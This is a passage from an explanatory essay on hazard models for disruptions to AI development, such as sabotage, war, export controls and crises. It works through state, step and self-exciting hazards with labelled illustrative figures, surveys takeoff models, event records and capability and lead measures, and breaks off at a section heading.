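# Modelling disruptions that AI progress itself makes more likely: state-dependent and self-exciting hazard models

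## Why the rate of disruption should be allowed to change

A hazard model describes how likely an event is at each moment in time. Actuaries use such models for deaths, and engineers use them for machine failures. They can also describe disruptions of AI development, meaning events outside the research process that slow or stop the work, such as sabotage, a supply cut-off, a war or a financial crisis. Disruptions matter most during a takeoff, the period in which AI speeds up AI research and capability rises quickly, because a takeoff may provoke the very events that interrupt it. For example, a state that sees its rival pulling ahead has a new reason to act. A model with a fixed rate of disruption cannot represent this effect.

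### From a monthly rate to a probability

The hazard rate, or intensity, is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given what has happened so far. Its symbol is λ. Over a very short interval dt the chance of an event is λ(t)dt, so the chance of no event is 1 − λ(t)dt. A long period without an event is a run of short intervals without one, and the chances multiply. As the intervals shrink, the product tends to e^(−H), where

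H = ∫ λ(t) dt

is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate added up over the period. The quantity e^(−H) is the survival probability, and the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose the rate of disruption is 0.5% a month for 24 months. Then H = 0.005 × 24 = 0.12, and the chance of at least one disruption is 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11.3%. This is slightly less than 12% because 0.12 is the expected number of disruptions, which counts every disruption in the few possible futures that have more than one.

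If the rate is constant and events do not influence each other, they form a Poisson process. The number of events in the period then follows a Poisson distribution with mean H. In the example, there is an 88.7% chance of no disruption, a 10.6% chance of exactly one and a 0.7% chance of two or more. The average wait for a disruption is 200 months. The process is also memoryless, so after ten years without a disruption, next month's rate is still 0.5%.

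The formula 1 − e^(−H) does not need a constant rate. It depends only on H, the total hazard over the period, as long as the hazard's path is fixed in advance. When the path depends on something uncertain, such as how fast capability will grow, the modeller has to compute e^(−H) for each possible path and then take the average, weighted by probability. Averaging H first overstates the chance of a disruption. If H is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.22, using its mean of 0.12 gives 11.3%, while the correct figure is 10.9%. The gap widens as the possible values of H spread further apart.

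### What current takeoff models compute

Quantitative takeoff models trace compute, the automation of research and AI capability over time. The most detailed is probably the AI Futures Model, from the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, its main output is the path of AI's ability to automate and speed up AI software research, in three stages. The first runs from today to an AI that can do all of a company's coding, the second from there to one that makes human researchers obsolete, and the third on to superintelligence. The model's inputs are projections of compute and human labour, in which growth can slow, but only gradually, as chip production, investment or energy run into limits.

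A stripped-down relative shows where a disruption would have to enter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, has one main equation:

S′(t) = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is its rate of growth. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents set how strongly labour and compute contribute and how quickly further improvements get harder. The modeller supplies L and C as series, with compute growing 2.6-fold every year until 2029. The modeller would also have to enter a blockade of chip exports, as a sudden drop in C, because nothing in the equation can cause one.

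The AI Futures Model has the same gap, which its developers have made explicit. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for slowdowns, and that some of them had been assuming there would be none. Since then, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

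GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, has the same omission for different reasons. In *GATE* (2025), investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. A single imaginary planner makes every investment decision to maximise the value of consumption over time, so the model has no rivals who might commit sabotage. Adjustment costs limit supply smoothly, by making it expensive to expand the stock of chips quickly. An optional add-on introduces uncertainty only about how much compute a given degree of automation requires. The paper's long discussion of limitations includes the lack of strategic behaviour among AI firms, but does not cover wars, sudden supply shocks or financial crises. Epoch AI calls the outputs conditional forecasts, which assume that capability grows only through more physical compute and better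 algorithms.

None of these three models includes a hazard rate for disruption by rivals, whether fitted or guessed. Leaving it out is reasonable given the models' purpose. Lifland and his co-authors think a forecast of the fastest feasible path is more informative than one that tries to weigh every possible slowdown, and it is certainly easier to check. But anyone who wants to know when a milestone will actually arrive also needs the hazard rate. If the fastest path takes 24 months, the chance of completing it without disruption is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard over those months.

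The AI 2027 group's role-playing exercises suggest that H is not negligible. AI 2027 reports that cyberattacks occur in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a third world war in a few. These games can't be used to estimate real-world frequencies, because the organisers choose the starting point and the players risk nothing, but they do show how readily disruption arises once rivals can act.

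### Outside shocks and provoked shocks

Some disruptions, called exogenous shocks, would occur at the same rate regardless of AI progress. The Iran war of 2026 is a nearly pure example. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. That cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and blocked exports from a region that supplies a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) does not trace the outbreak to AI capability.

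In April, during a shaky ceasefire, Epoch AI expected limited damage even from a long closure. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%, but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, spent less than 3% of its revenue on electricity. Gulf investment in AI looked more exposed. Iran had also struck data centres in the region and threatened Stargate UAE, a very large site under construction for OpenAI. So AI can influence what a war hits without influencing when the war starts.

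Endogenous shocks are the ones that AI progress makes more or less likely. A rival's sabotage of a leading laboratory is the obvious case. Many kinds of event belong partly to each group. China might blockade Taiwan for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, or because its leaders fear what American laboratories will have built by next year. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a conflict there would almost certainly slow AI by disrupting access to compute, and calls for modelling of the effect. For such an event the modeller can split the hazard in two,

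λ(t) = λ₀ + λ₁(t),

with λ₀ for the outside causes and λ₁(t) for whatever AI progress adds.

The split matters because a faster takeoff can lower one part and raise the other. If all the causes are outside ones, then at the illustrative rate of 0.5% a month, shortening the takeoff from 24 months to 12 halves H to 0.06 and cuts the chance of a disruption from 11.3% to 5.8%, because there is less time for anything to go wrong. A provoked hazard need not shrink, and may grow if the speed alarms the rival. A modeller who uses only a constant rate therefore assumes, without arguing for it, that a faster takeoff is less likely to be disrupted.

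### The argument that a takeoff raises the risk of war

The clearest case for a provoked hazard comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. It starts from a puzzle in international relations. War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should always leave both better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon listed three reasons why rational states may still fail to reach one: they can't commit to keep a bargain, they hold private information and have motives to misrepresent it, or the thing at stake can't be divided. Cotton-Barratt asks how an AI takeoff would affect each of these.

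A large technological lead would do the most damage to states' ability to make credible promises. States mostly keep their promises today because they will deal with each other again and can expect punishment for breaking them. For example, rivals could retaliate against a nuclear attack. If one state pulled so far ahead in technology that it could soon prevent any retaliation, its promise not to use that power would be worth little, because nothing would enforce it once the power existed. The state that is behind can foresee this and may conclude that war now is better than helplessness later. Such a war would be a preventive attack, one made because the attacker expects its position to worsen.

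The leading state can also have a motive to attack. If new weapons favour attack over defence, it might strike to stop a rival from developing them, even when it is far ahead. If a coming technology would let one side destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, the incentive to fight can arise before the technology exists.

Rapid technological change gives each side more private information and makes that information more valuable. A state may then go to war because it wrongly believes a rival has an insurmountable lead. Like Fearon, Cotton-Barratt gives little weight to indivisible stakes, but he adds some less rational causes of war: leaders who don't understand an unprecedented situation, leaders who expect to gain personally, and national pride that rules out agreements involving any loss of sovereignty.

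Cotton-Barratt offers no confident estimate of how much these mechanisms raise the hazard. He observes that someone who knew none of them might think a tenfold fall in the risk of nuclear war as likely as a tenfold rise, and that even this would be alarming. The expected rate would then be about five times the present one, since the average of 10 and 0.1 is about five. AI could also reduce the risk by helping to inspect arsenals, negotiate treaties or judge whether the parties are keeping them. But he expects the danger to arrive before anyone trusts such tools enough to rely on them, so the hazard would rise during the takeoff and perhaps fall afterwards.

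The argument is about all-out war, the rarest and most severe disruption. It probably applies with more force to sabotage, which requires a smaller sacrifice from the attacker and so takes less fear to justify. But the argument is theoretical, and it holds only if the rival notices what is happening. The evidence for that is mixed so far. In the AI 2027 scenario, China's government was consolidating the country's AI projects and putting great effort into acquiring compute by mid-2026. In August the AI Futures Project, whose members say they are not China experts, judged that this had apparently not happened, even though AI was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Rivals therefore either react less than the argument implies or react late.

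### What a constant rate hides

A constant rate can't represent a late reaction, because it puts the same risk in a month when nobody is worried as in a month when a rival expects to be overtaken for good. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* uses a nuclear analogy for the rival's position. Russia has no bomb and hears that America will have one next year. It can surrender or try something desperate to destroy the programme, but it has to decide before then.

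The table compares two invented hazards with the same total. In one, the rate is 0.5% a month throughout. In the other, it is 0.1% a month for 21 months and 3.3% a month for the last three, when the rival sees that it may soon lose its chance.

| Period | Chance of a disruption, constant rate | Chance of a disruption, changing rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 21 months | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Last 3 months | 1.5% | 9.4% |
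| All 24 months | 11.3% | 11.3% |

Someone who only wants the overall chance of a disruption could use either, but the choice matters when the rate has to be estimated from data. An analyst who got the rate for the 21 quiet months exactly right and extended it to the end would put the chance of a disruption over the whole period at 2.4%, when the true figure is 11.3%. Calm years before a takeoff are poor evidence about the rate of disruption during the takeoff.

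The two hazards also differ in what a disruption would interrupt and which precautions would help most. Under the changing rate, more than four-fifths of the cumulative hazard falls in the final three months, when AI is near its most capable and the leader has most to lose. Hardening data centres in those months, or reaching an agreement that keeps the rival from feeling cornered, is therefore worth far more than the same effort a year earlier. Under the constant rate, hardening data centres in the final three months removes little of the risk.

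A constant rate needs only one parameter, and for outside shocks like the Hormuz closure it may work as well as anything more elaborate. For provoked shocks, a model can let the rate vary in four ways, alone or in combination.

The hazard can depend on capability and its growth, so that risk builds up with each month spent at a given level (a state hazard) or each unit of capability gained (a step hazard). It can also depend on the perceived lead, which is how far ahead one side believes the other to be. Past events can matter too. In a Hawkes process, each disruption temporarily raises the rate of further ones, as when one act of sabotage provokes another. Finally, the hazard can jump between lasting regimes, such as calm and crisis, that each have their own rate.

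In all four, the modeller picks a formula for the rate. The alternative is to derive the rate from the players' choices. The modeller writes down what each side in a race wants, what it knows and what it would lose by attacking, and works out when it would choose to attack. Sabotage is then a decision, and the threat of it can deter a leader from racing ahead at all. This approach is the closest to Cotton-Barratt's argument, but it requires the most guesses about what governments want and believe.

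## Decide which events count and how to measure capability, growth and lead

All of these models need a rule for which events count, and most also need a figure for capability, its growth or the lead at each date. These choices can matter more than the formula. Moving the severity threshold alone can change the estimated rate tenfold.

### What counts as a disruption

A usable definition of a disruption specifies the type of event, who caused it, whose AI development it interrupted, how severe it must be and whether it can happen again.

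Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, offer a starting list of types of hostile act. They describe how one state could degrade another's AI capacity through its accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI), electricity, water, data sets or skilled workers. It could do this physically, as in Iran's drone attacks on data centres, or through cyber operations, economic coercion or diplomacy. They leave poisoned training data and tampered chips for later versions of their model, but a study of sabotage should include both.

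An event's target matters as much as its attacker. An American ban on chip exports slows Chinese development and tends to widen the American lead, so it belongs in a different hazard from Chinese sabotage of an American laboratory. Some events affect both countries, but unequally. According to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions of the chip supply chain, so a model would need a separate effect size for each country when it includes a blockade.

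In June 2026, the US government intervened over a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and Anthropic removed all users' access to its Fable and Mythos models, according to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*. Customers lost the models, but Anthropic's researchers could presumably continue their work, so the event counts as a disruption in a study of deployment but probably not in a study of development.

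The other case is a delay that Anthropic chose. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by six weeks, to January. The length is unusually clear, but the delay came from inside the research process, so it isn't a disruption in the sense used here. Anthropic also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve later ones. That wait would count as a disruption if Congress imposed it.

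A terminal event ends the process being modelled, so each simulated takeoff can have at most one, while a recurrent event can happen again. The same kind of event can be either, depending on the question. A war over Taiwan is terminal in a model of the first uninterrupted run to superintelligence, but recurrent in a model of the next thirty years. Recurrent events also need a rule for separating one from the next, since Iran's strikes on several data centres could be several events or a single campaign. Merging everything the same attacker does within, say, 30 days reduces double counting but removes much of the clustering that a Hawkes model is supposed to measure.

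### Severity thresholds and event sizes

The most useful measure of a disruption's size is months of delay to the leading project, because a takeoff simulation can apply it directly. Share of compute lost is easier to observe, and the modeller can convert it into a delay by assuming how research speed depends on compute. Suppose an attack removes 30% of a laboratory's compute for ten months. The laboratory loses three months of progress if research speed is proportional to compute, but only about 1.6 months if speed rises with the square root of compute, since √0.7 is about 0.84.

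The table shows how the threshold affects the rate. The record behind it is invented and covers ten years.

| Minimum delay counted | Events in ten years | Rate per month | Chance of at least one in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 48 | 0.40 | over 99.9% |
| 1 month | 12 | 0.10 | 90.9% |
| 3 months | 4 | 0.033 | 55.1% |
| 12 months | 1 | 0.0083 | 18.1% |

All four rows describe the same world, so "the risk of disruption" could refer to any of them unless a threshold is given. The rate in the bottom row is estimated from a single event and would be zero without it.

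The invented sizes follow a power law, in which the rate of events of at least size x is

λ(x) = λ(1) · x^(−α),

with x in months and α equal to 1. Tripling the threshold then cuts the rate to a third. With a larger α, severe events are rarer still. The formula lets a modeller carry a rate from a threshold with plenty of data to one with little, though only if the same law holds at both ends, which is hard to check where events are few.

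Small events may still matter in total. Under this law, delays of one to three months add about 13 months over the ten years, and delays of three to nine months add about another 13. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar point about accidents and misuse involving AI. Each plausible case it cites would cost from millions of dollars to billions or more and fall well short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel much of AI's benefit.

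Dollar thresholds are less suitable for a long record because, as AI companies grow, more incidents pass a fixed sum even if the attacks have not changed. A threshold in months of delay avoids this problem, but the length of a recent delay may stay uncertain until the delayed model appears.

### Records of past events

There seems to be no standard record of disruptions to AI development, so a modeller has to assemble one from lists that people keep for other reasons.

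Export controls and sanctions are the most reliably dated events, because governments publish the dates. The US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods, dates from 1997. The department's broad controls on advanced chips for China date from October 2022. AI progress is clearly a cause of the chip controls, since the US government justified them partly by the military uses of AI.

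The size of the chip curbs' effect is much less certain, because smuggling offsets it. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Linford (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang concedes chips reached China, on the record*, writes that the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has acknowledged under oath reports of smuggling, after a denial in 2025. Linford adds that lawmakers want to write further chip curbs into the defence bill. A modeller has to decide whether such a curb starts when Congress passes it, when it takes effect or when chips stop arriving.

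Records of state cyber operations are a closer match for sabotage. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists significant incidents since 2006, including attacks on governments and on defence and technology companies, as well as economic crimes that cost more than a million dollars. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset covers operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020. Both lists omit incidents that victims never noticed or disclosed, and an intrusion may come to light long after it began.

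AI progress could well increase these attacks by making laboratories more valuable targets and lowering the cost of attacks. It could also increase detection. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos arrived, a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. If AI also helps victims spot intrusions, the number of recorded attacks will rise even if the actual number doesn't.

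The Militarized Interstate Disputes data, from the academic Correlates of War project, cover threats, displays and uses of force between states from 1816 to 2014. AI progress is not a plausible cause of any of these disputes, so the data can help estimate λ₀, the part of the hazard due to outside causes, but not how AI changes the hazard.

Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello's Geopolitical Risk Index measures the share of newspaper articles about war, terrorism and international tension. It has monthly values from 1985, and from 1900 in a version that uses fewer newspapers. A modeller would either let the hazard depend on the index or treat each month in which it passes some level as an event. Recent values may partly reflect AI rivalry, but they may also reflect editors' interests.

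AI incident databases are the easiest to misuse. The AI Incident Database, open to the public since 2020, collects reports of harm from AI systems. Jackson uses similar records from the OECD, which include cases of agents leaking sensitive information. These databases only include incidents that AI helped cause, so the count tends to rise as more people use AI. Hardly any of these incidents interrupt AI development. They are better treated as possible triggers of a disruption, such as an accident that leads a government to order a halt.

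A cut in AI companies' planned spending on data centres is a better event to count than a fall in share prices, because many market falls would not affect research. Bitcoin fell 14% in early December 2026 after a US warning about encryption, as Linford notes in *Nvidia's sign-offs give way to evidence anyone can check* (2026), and it would be odd to count that fall. Market crashes do have daily data for many decades, and a fall of 20% is the usual definition of a bear market. AI progress is also a plausible cause of a crash now that AI companies make up so much of the market's value, whether because investors expect too much or because AI unsettles other businesses.

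### Measuring capability

The broadest public measure of capability is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. A statistical model infers each benchmark's difficulty from AI models' overlapping results, and good performance on harder tests is more informative. Epoch AI fixed the arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The top score is now 173, according to Epoch AI's reference page *Claude Opus 4.5*.

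To turn an ECI score E into the capability index c, the modeller picks a start E₀ and an end E₁ for the takeoff:

c = (E − E₀) / (E₁ − E₀).

For example, if E₀ = 173 and E₁ = 201, a gain of 14 points moves c from 0 to 0.5. The choice of E₁ is a judgement, because the ECI has no maximum and nobody knows which score would correspond to superintelligence.

Epoch AI refits all the scores together as results come in, so old scores change. Its data from 1 September 2026 listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 150 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153. The reference page now shows 152 and 153, so two-thirds of the gap between these two 2025 models has disappeared, although neither model changed. Other indices have the same problem. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company, scored GPT-6 Astra at 53 in September but has also listed it at 57 under the same index name. A modeller should download a whole series on one day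 instead of adding new scores to old ones.

A single number also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The software engineering score may be the better guide to a takeoff driven by AI research, but it still measures test performance. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own tasks. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

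METR's time horizon is a more concrete measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent would complete half the time. To estimate it, METR gives each agent well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve for the chance of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

But the tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models reliably. In January METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Within weeks it called the larger suite nearly saturated. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current central figure as about 12 hours for that model and at least 16 for an early version of Claude Mythos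 Preview. METR added the Mythos result in May 2026 and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The time horizon therefore tracks progress well up to early 2026 but is a poor measure of current frontier models.

Both measures mainly track released models. Laboratories use new models internally before release, and during a takeoff they may have reason to withhold the best ones. Public scores can also differ from the capability a laboratory has for its own use. According to *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second*, Anthropic planned but then dropped a safeguard that would have secretly weakened Fable 5 for people using it to develop competing AI. If a hazard depends on true capability, the modeller should add an allowance for unreleased models and try a range of values for it.

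### Measuring growth

Since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models that did not reason step by step before answering. *METR Time Horizons* also reports faster growth, with the doubling time falling from 7 months to 3.5, but warns that the choice of tasks may explain part of the change. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 4.3 months, which roughly agrees with METR's figure.

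Growth measured over a few weeks is mostly noise. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the record rises from 158.6 on 5 March 2026 to 161.7 on 23 April and 162.5 on 9 June. The apparent growth rate was 24 points a year in the first period and 6 in the second. But the 90% interval for the June model's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of normal progress. If a hazard model used the raw differences, its hazard would jump with each release.

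A slope fitted over the previous year is steadier. It should use only scores from before the date in question, since a government deciding in April could not react to a model released in June. If the hazard comes from a rival's alarm, the scores to use are those published at the time, even if Epoch AI has since revised them.

### Measuring the lead

The simplest measure of a lead is how many months earlier the leader reached the follower's current score. The table gives this figure for five models that each set a record among Chinese models, based on Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026.

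| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First US model to reach that score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, 17 December 2024 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, 16 April 2025 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 5.2 |
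| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 4.4 |

On these figures, China was about four and a half months behind in July 2026, but moving Kimi K3 to either end of its 90% interval gives a range of 2.8 to 7.1 months. The measured lag also grows whenever the follower releases nothing. No Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3 by 1 September, so the lag had grown to 5.9 months, though neither side's underlying pace may have changed.

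Comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models is a separate exercise, although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was 6.9 months behind the first closed model to reach its score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity was six to seven months behind in October. The true gaps may be larger. Epoch AI acknowledges some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily for benchmarks.

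Other rankings give different results. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that American and Chinese models have traded the top place several times, according to Tech Jack Solutions. A lead between countries is also different from a lead between companies. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year, but no model since has stayed there for much more than three months. A rival government probably cares about the lead between countries, while a laboratory deciding whether to cut corners on safety cares about its own lead over other laboratories.

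Compute stock is a better guide to who will be ahead next year. Clancy and Naugle assume that national power in AI depends on total computing capacity, and add counts of a country's frontier models in the newest generation, in the last three generations and overall. If compute grows at a steady rate, capacity ratios can be converted into leads in months. At the 2.6-fold annual growth in METR's timelines note, a country with half its rival's compute is about nine months behind. But smuggled chips are hard to count, and chips without enough electricity add little usable capacity.

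A preventive attack depends on the lead that officials perceive, and their statements are the most direct evidence of it. A researcher could collect speeches, testimony and strategy documents, and code each one by date, speaker and the size of lead it implies. Such statements are few and seldom give the lead in months. They are also partly tactical, because an official who wants a bigger budget has reason to describe the rival as close behind. Officials' private beliefs may differ from their statements, and both may be wrong, so a model should keep the perceived lead separate from the measured one.

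Officials may also have different races in mind. Jackson lists five, including the races to develop artificial general intelligence, to adopt AI across the economy and to gain military power from it. A country can be ahead in one and behind in another, and a military planner may react to a lead that doesn't appear on any benchmark.

### Calendar months or capability gained

The hazard also needs a unit of exposure to risk. A state hazard uses calendar time, the number of months that pass, and a step hazard uses capability time, the number of points gained. If h is the hazard per point and g is growth in points per month, the monthly hazard is h × g.

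Suppose six disruptions occurred over 24 months in which the ECI rose by 28 points. The rate is then 0.25 disruptions per month, or 0.21 per ECI point. If progress becomes four times as fast, the ECI rises by 56 points over the next 12 months. We would expect three disruptions in that year using the monthly rate, but twelve using the rate per point.

The past record can help to choose between them only if the speed of progress has varied, which it has, a little. Under a pure capability clock, the monthly rate of provoked events would have risen 2.3-fold when ECI growth rose from 6 points a year to 14. The export-control and cyber records cover that change, but much else in US-China relations changed as well.

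Causes are probably a better guide. The timing of harvest failures, elections and most regional wars depends on calendar time rather than AI progress. A rival's alarm at a new cyber weapon depends on when the capability appears, however soon that is. Many provoked events depend on both calendar time and AI progress, since a government alarmed by a milestone still needs months to plan an attack. In a very fast takeoff, it might not have enough time.

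The choice of clock also affects event sizes. A six-week pause removes 1.6 ECI points of progress at the recent pace, and about 6.5 if progress is four times as fast. A modeller who records delays in months should therefore also record how fast capability was growing when each delay happened.

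## Make the hazard depend on capability and its growth

Calendar time and capability gains can both contribute to the same hazard. Suppose a rival fears the leader's AI-built cyber weapons. Every month that the leader holds them brings another chance of a clash, and every improvement gives the rival a new reason to act. The simplest hazard with both effects is

λ(t) = h(c) + k(c) · v, where v = dc/dt.

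Here c is the capability index, v is its growth per month, h(c) is the state hazard per month and k(c) is the step hazard per unit of capability. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction between state and step risks to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Asteroid strikes are a typical state risk, because the total chance of a collision grows with each year that humanity cannot deflect asteroids.

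### How speed changes the total

Adding up λ over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H. If capability keeps rising, the takeoff passes through each level once, and a small gain dc takes dc/v months. Replacing dt with dc/v gives

H = ∫₀¹ h(c)/v dc + ∫₀¹ k(c) dc.

The speed cancels out of the second integral, so a linear step hazard adds up to the same total at any speed, even one that varies along the way. Going twice as fast doubles the monthly rate but halves the number of months. In the first integral the speed stays in the denominator, so crossing the same range faster lowers the total state hazard, and doubling the speed at every level halves it.

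The cancellation works only if the step hazard is proportional to speed. It may not be, since a rival might stay calm through one alarming advance every six months but panic when three arrive in one month. Let r(v) be the monthly step hazard at speed v, with r(0) = 0. A small capability gain dc then adds (r(v)/v)dc to H. On a graph of r against v, r(v)/v is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the curve at v. If the curve bends upwards (a convex hazard), this slope increases with v, so each unit of capability adds more hazard at higher speeds. If the curve bends downwards, each unit adds less at higher speeds, which could happen if the rival can prepare only one attack at a time.

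A power law covers all three cases. A monthly step hazard of k(c) · v^ζ contributes

∫₀¹ k(c) · v^(ζ−1) dc

to H. Doubling the speed leaves this total unchanged when ζ is 1, doubles it when ζ is 2 and cuts it by 29% when ζ is 1/2.

### One hazard at 24 months, three at 12

As an illustration, take a state hazard that starts at 0.5% a month and rises tenfold over the takeoff:

λ = 0.5% × e^(βc), with β = ln 10.

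If c rises linearly from 0 to 1 over T months, then

H = 0.005 × T × (10 − 1)/ln 10 ≈ 0.0195 × T.

A 24-month takeoff gives H = 0.469 and a 37% chance of at least one disruption, compared with H = 0.235 and a 21% chance for a 12-month takeoff.

A linear step hazard of 0.12 × 10^c per unit of capability has the same total as the state hazard over a 24-month takeoff. At that pace v is 1/24, so the monthly rate is again 0.5% × 10^c. A hazard quadratic in speed, 2.88 × 10^c × v², also gives that rate at that pace. The three hazards are identical in every month of a 24-month takeoff and differ at any other speed.

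| Type of hazard | Monthly rate | Chance of a disruption, 48-month takeoff | 24-month takeoff | 12-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.005 × 10^c | 61% | 37% | 21% |
| Step, linear in speed | 0.12 × 10^c × v | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Step, quadratic in speed | 2.88 × 10^c × v² | 21% | 37% | 61% |

Shortening the takeoff from 24 months to 12 can therefore cut the chance of a disruption by almost half, leave it unchanged, or raise it by almost two-thirds. We could not tell from a record of one steady takeoff which of these is right.

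The shape of the capability path matters as well as its length. If AI speeds up AI research, capability will probably accelerate instead of rising in a straight line. Suppose the takeoff still lasts 24 months, but the first half of the index takes 18 months and the second half takes 6. The state hazard gives a 29% chance of a disruption instead of 37%, because capability passes quickly through the most dangerous levels. The quadratic hazard gives 55%, because growth is fastest at those levels. The linear step hazard still gives 37%.

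### The growth rate that minimises risk

When a state hazard and a convex step hazard are both present, some intermediate speed is the safest. Suppose each supplies half of the cumulative hazard in the 24-month example. At a steady pace,

H = 0.235 × (T/24) + 0.235 × (24/T).

The total is lowest at 24 months, where the chance of a disruption is 37%. It is 44% for a takeoff of either 12 months or 48. More generally, the best speed at each level minimises h/v + k · v^(ζ−1), which for ζ above 1 gives

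v* = [h / ((ζ − 1) · k)]^(1/ζ).

The best speed rises with the state hazard and falls with the step hazard. If there is no state hazard, the best speed is zero. If the step hazard is linear, there is no best speed, because going faster always reduces the total state hazard without adding to the total step hazard.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this accounting to human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, which is much worse than a disruption. In its basic model, technology rises without limit and the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If the cumulative hazard over all future time is infinite, catastrophe is certain. A temporary speed-up cannot change that, though a permanent one sometimes can. If the cumulative hazard is finite, speeding up progress lowers it, even when the next few technologies are more dangerous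 than today's. Stopping progress for ever would keep the hazard constant and positive, which makes catastrophe certain eventually.

They then add a step hazard, which they call transition risk, proportional to technology's growth raised to the power ζ. Faster growth lowers total transition risk when ζ is below 1, has no effect when ζ is 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. But considering transition risk alone, complete stagnation is always safest, because the world then never reaches the later, riskier steps.

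A revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the paper, quotes the reasoning that a convex transition risk can make this rate finite, but any state risk keeps it above zero.

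The claim about state risk holds only if progress continues through every level and the hazard eventually falls fast enough for its total to be finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner justify the second condition with a model of policy in which a planner gives up some consumption to reduce the hazard. As people get richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls. Its total is finite only if the value of extra consumption falls steeply enough and spending on safety can outpace the dangers of new technology.

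The acceleration also has to bring forward everything that affects the hazard, including safety measures. In the paper's counterexample, danger grows with technology as (1 + t)^k, while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable and divide the hazard by (1 + t)². With k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, so the chance of survival is about 14%. With k = 1.5, technology improves faster, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

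Even when all the conditions hold, the benefit of speed can be small. In the paper's simulation, the chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead adds roughly 0.7 percentage points.

### Does the result hold for rivals?

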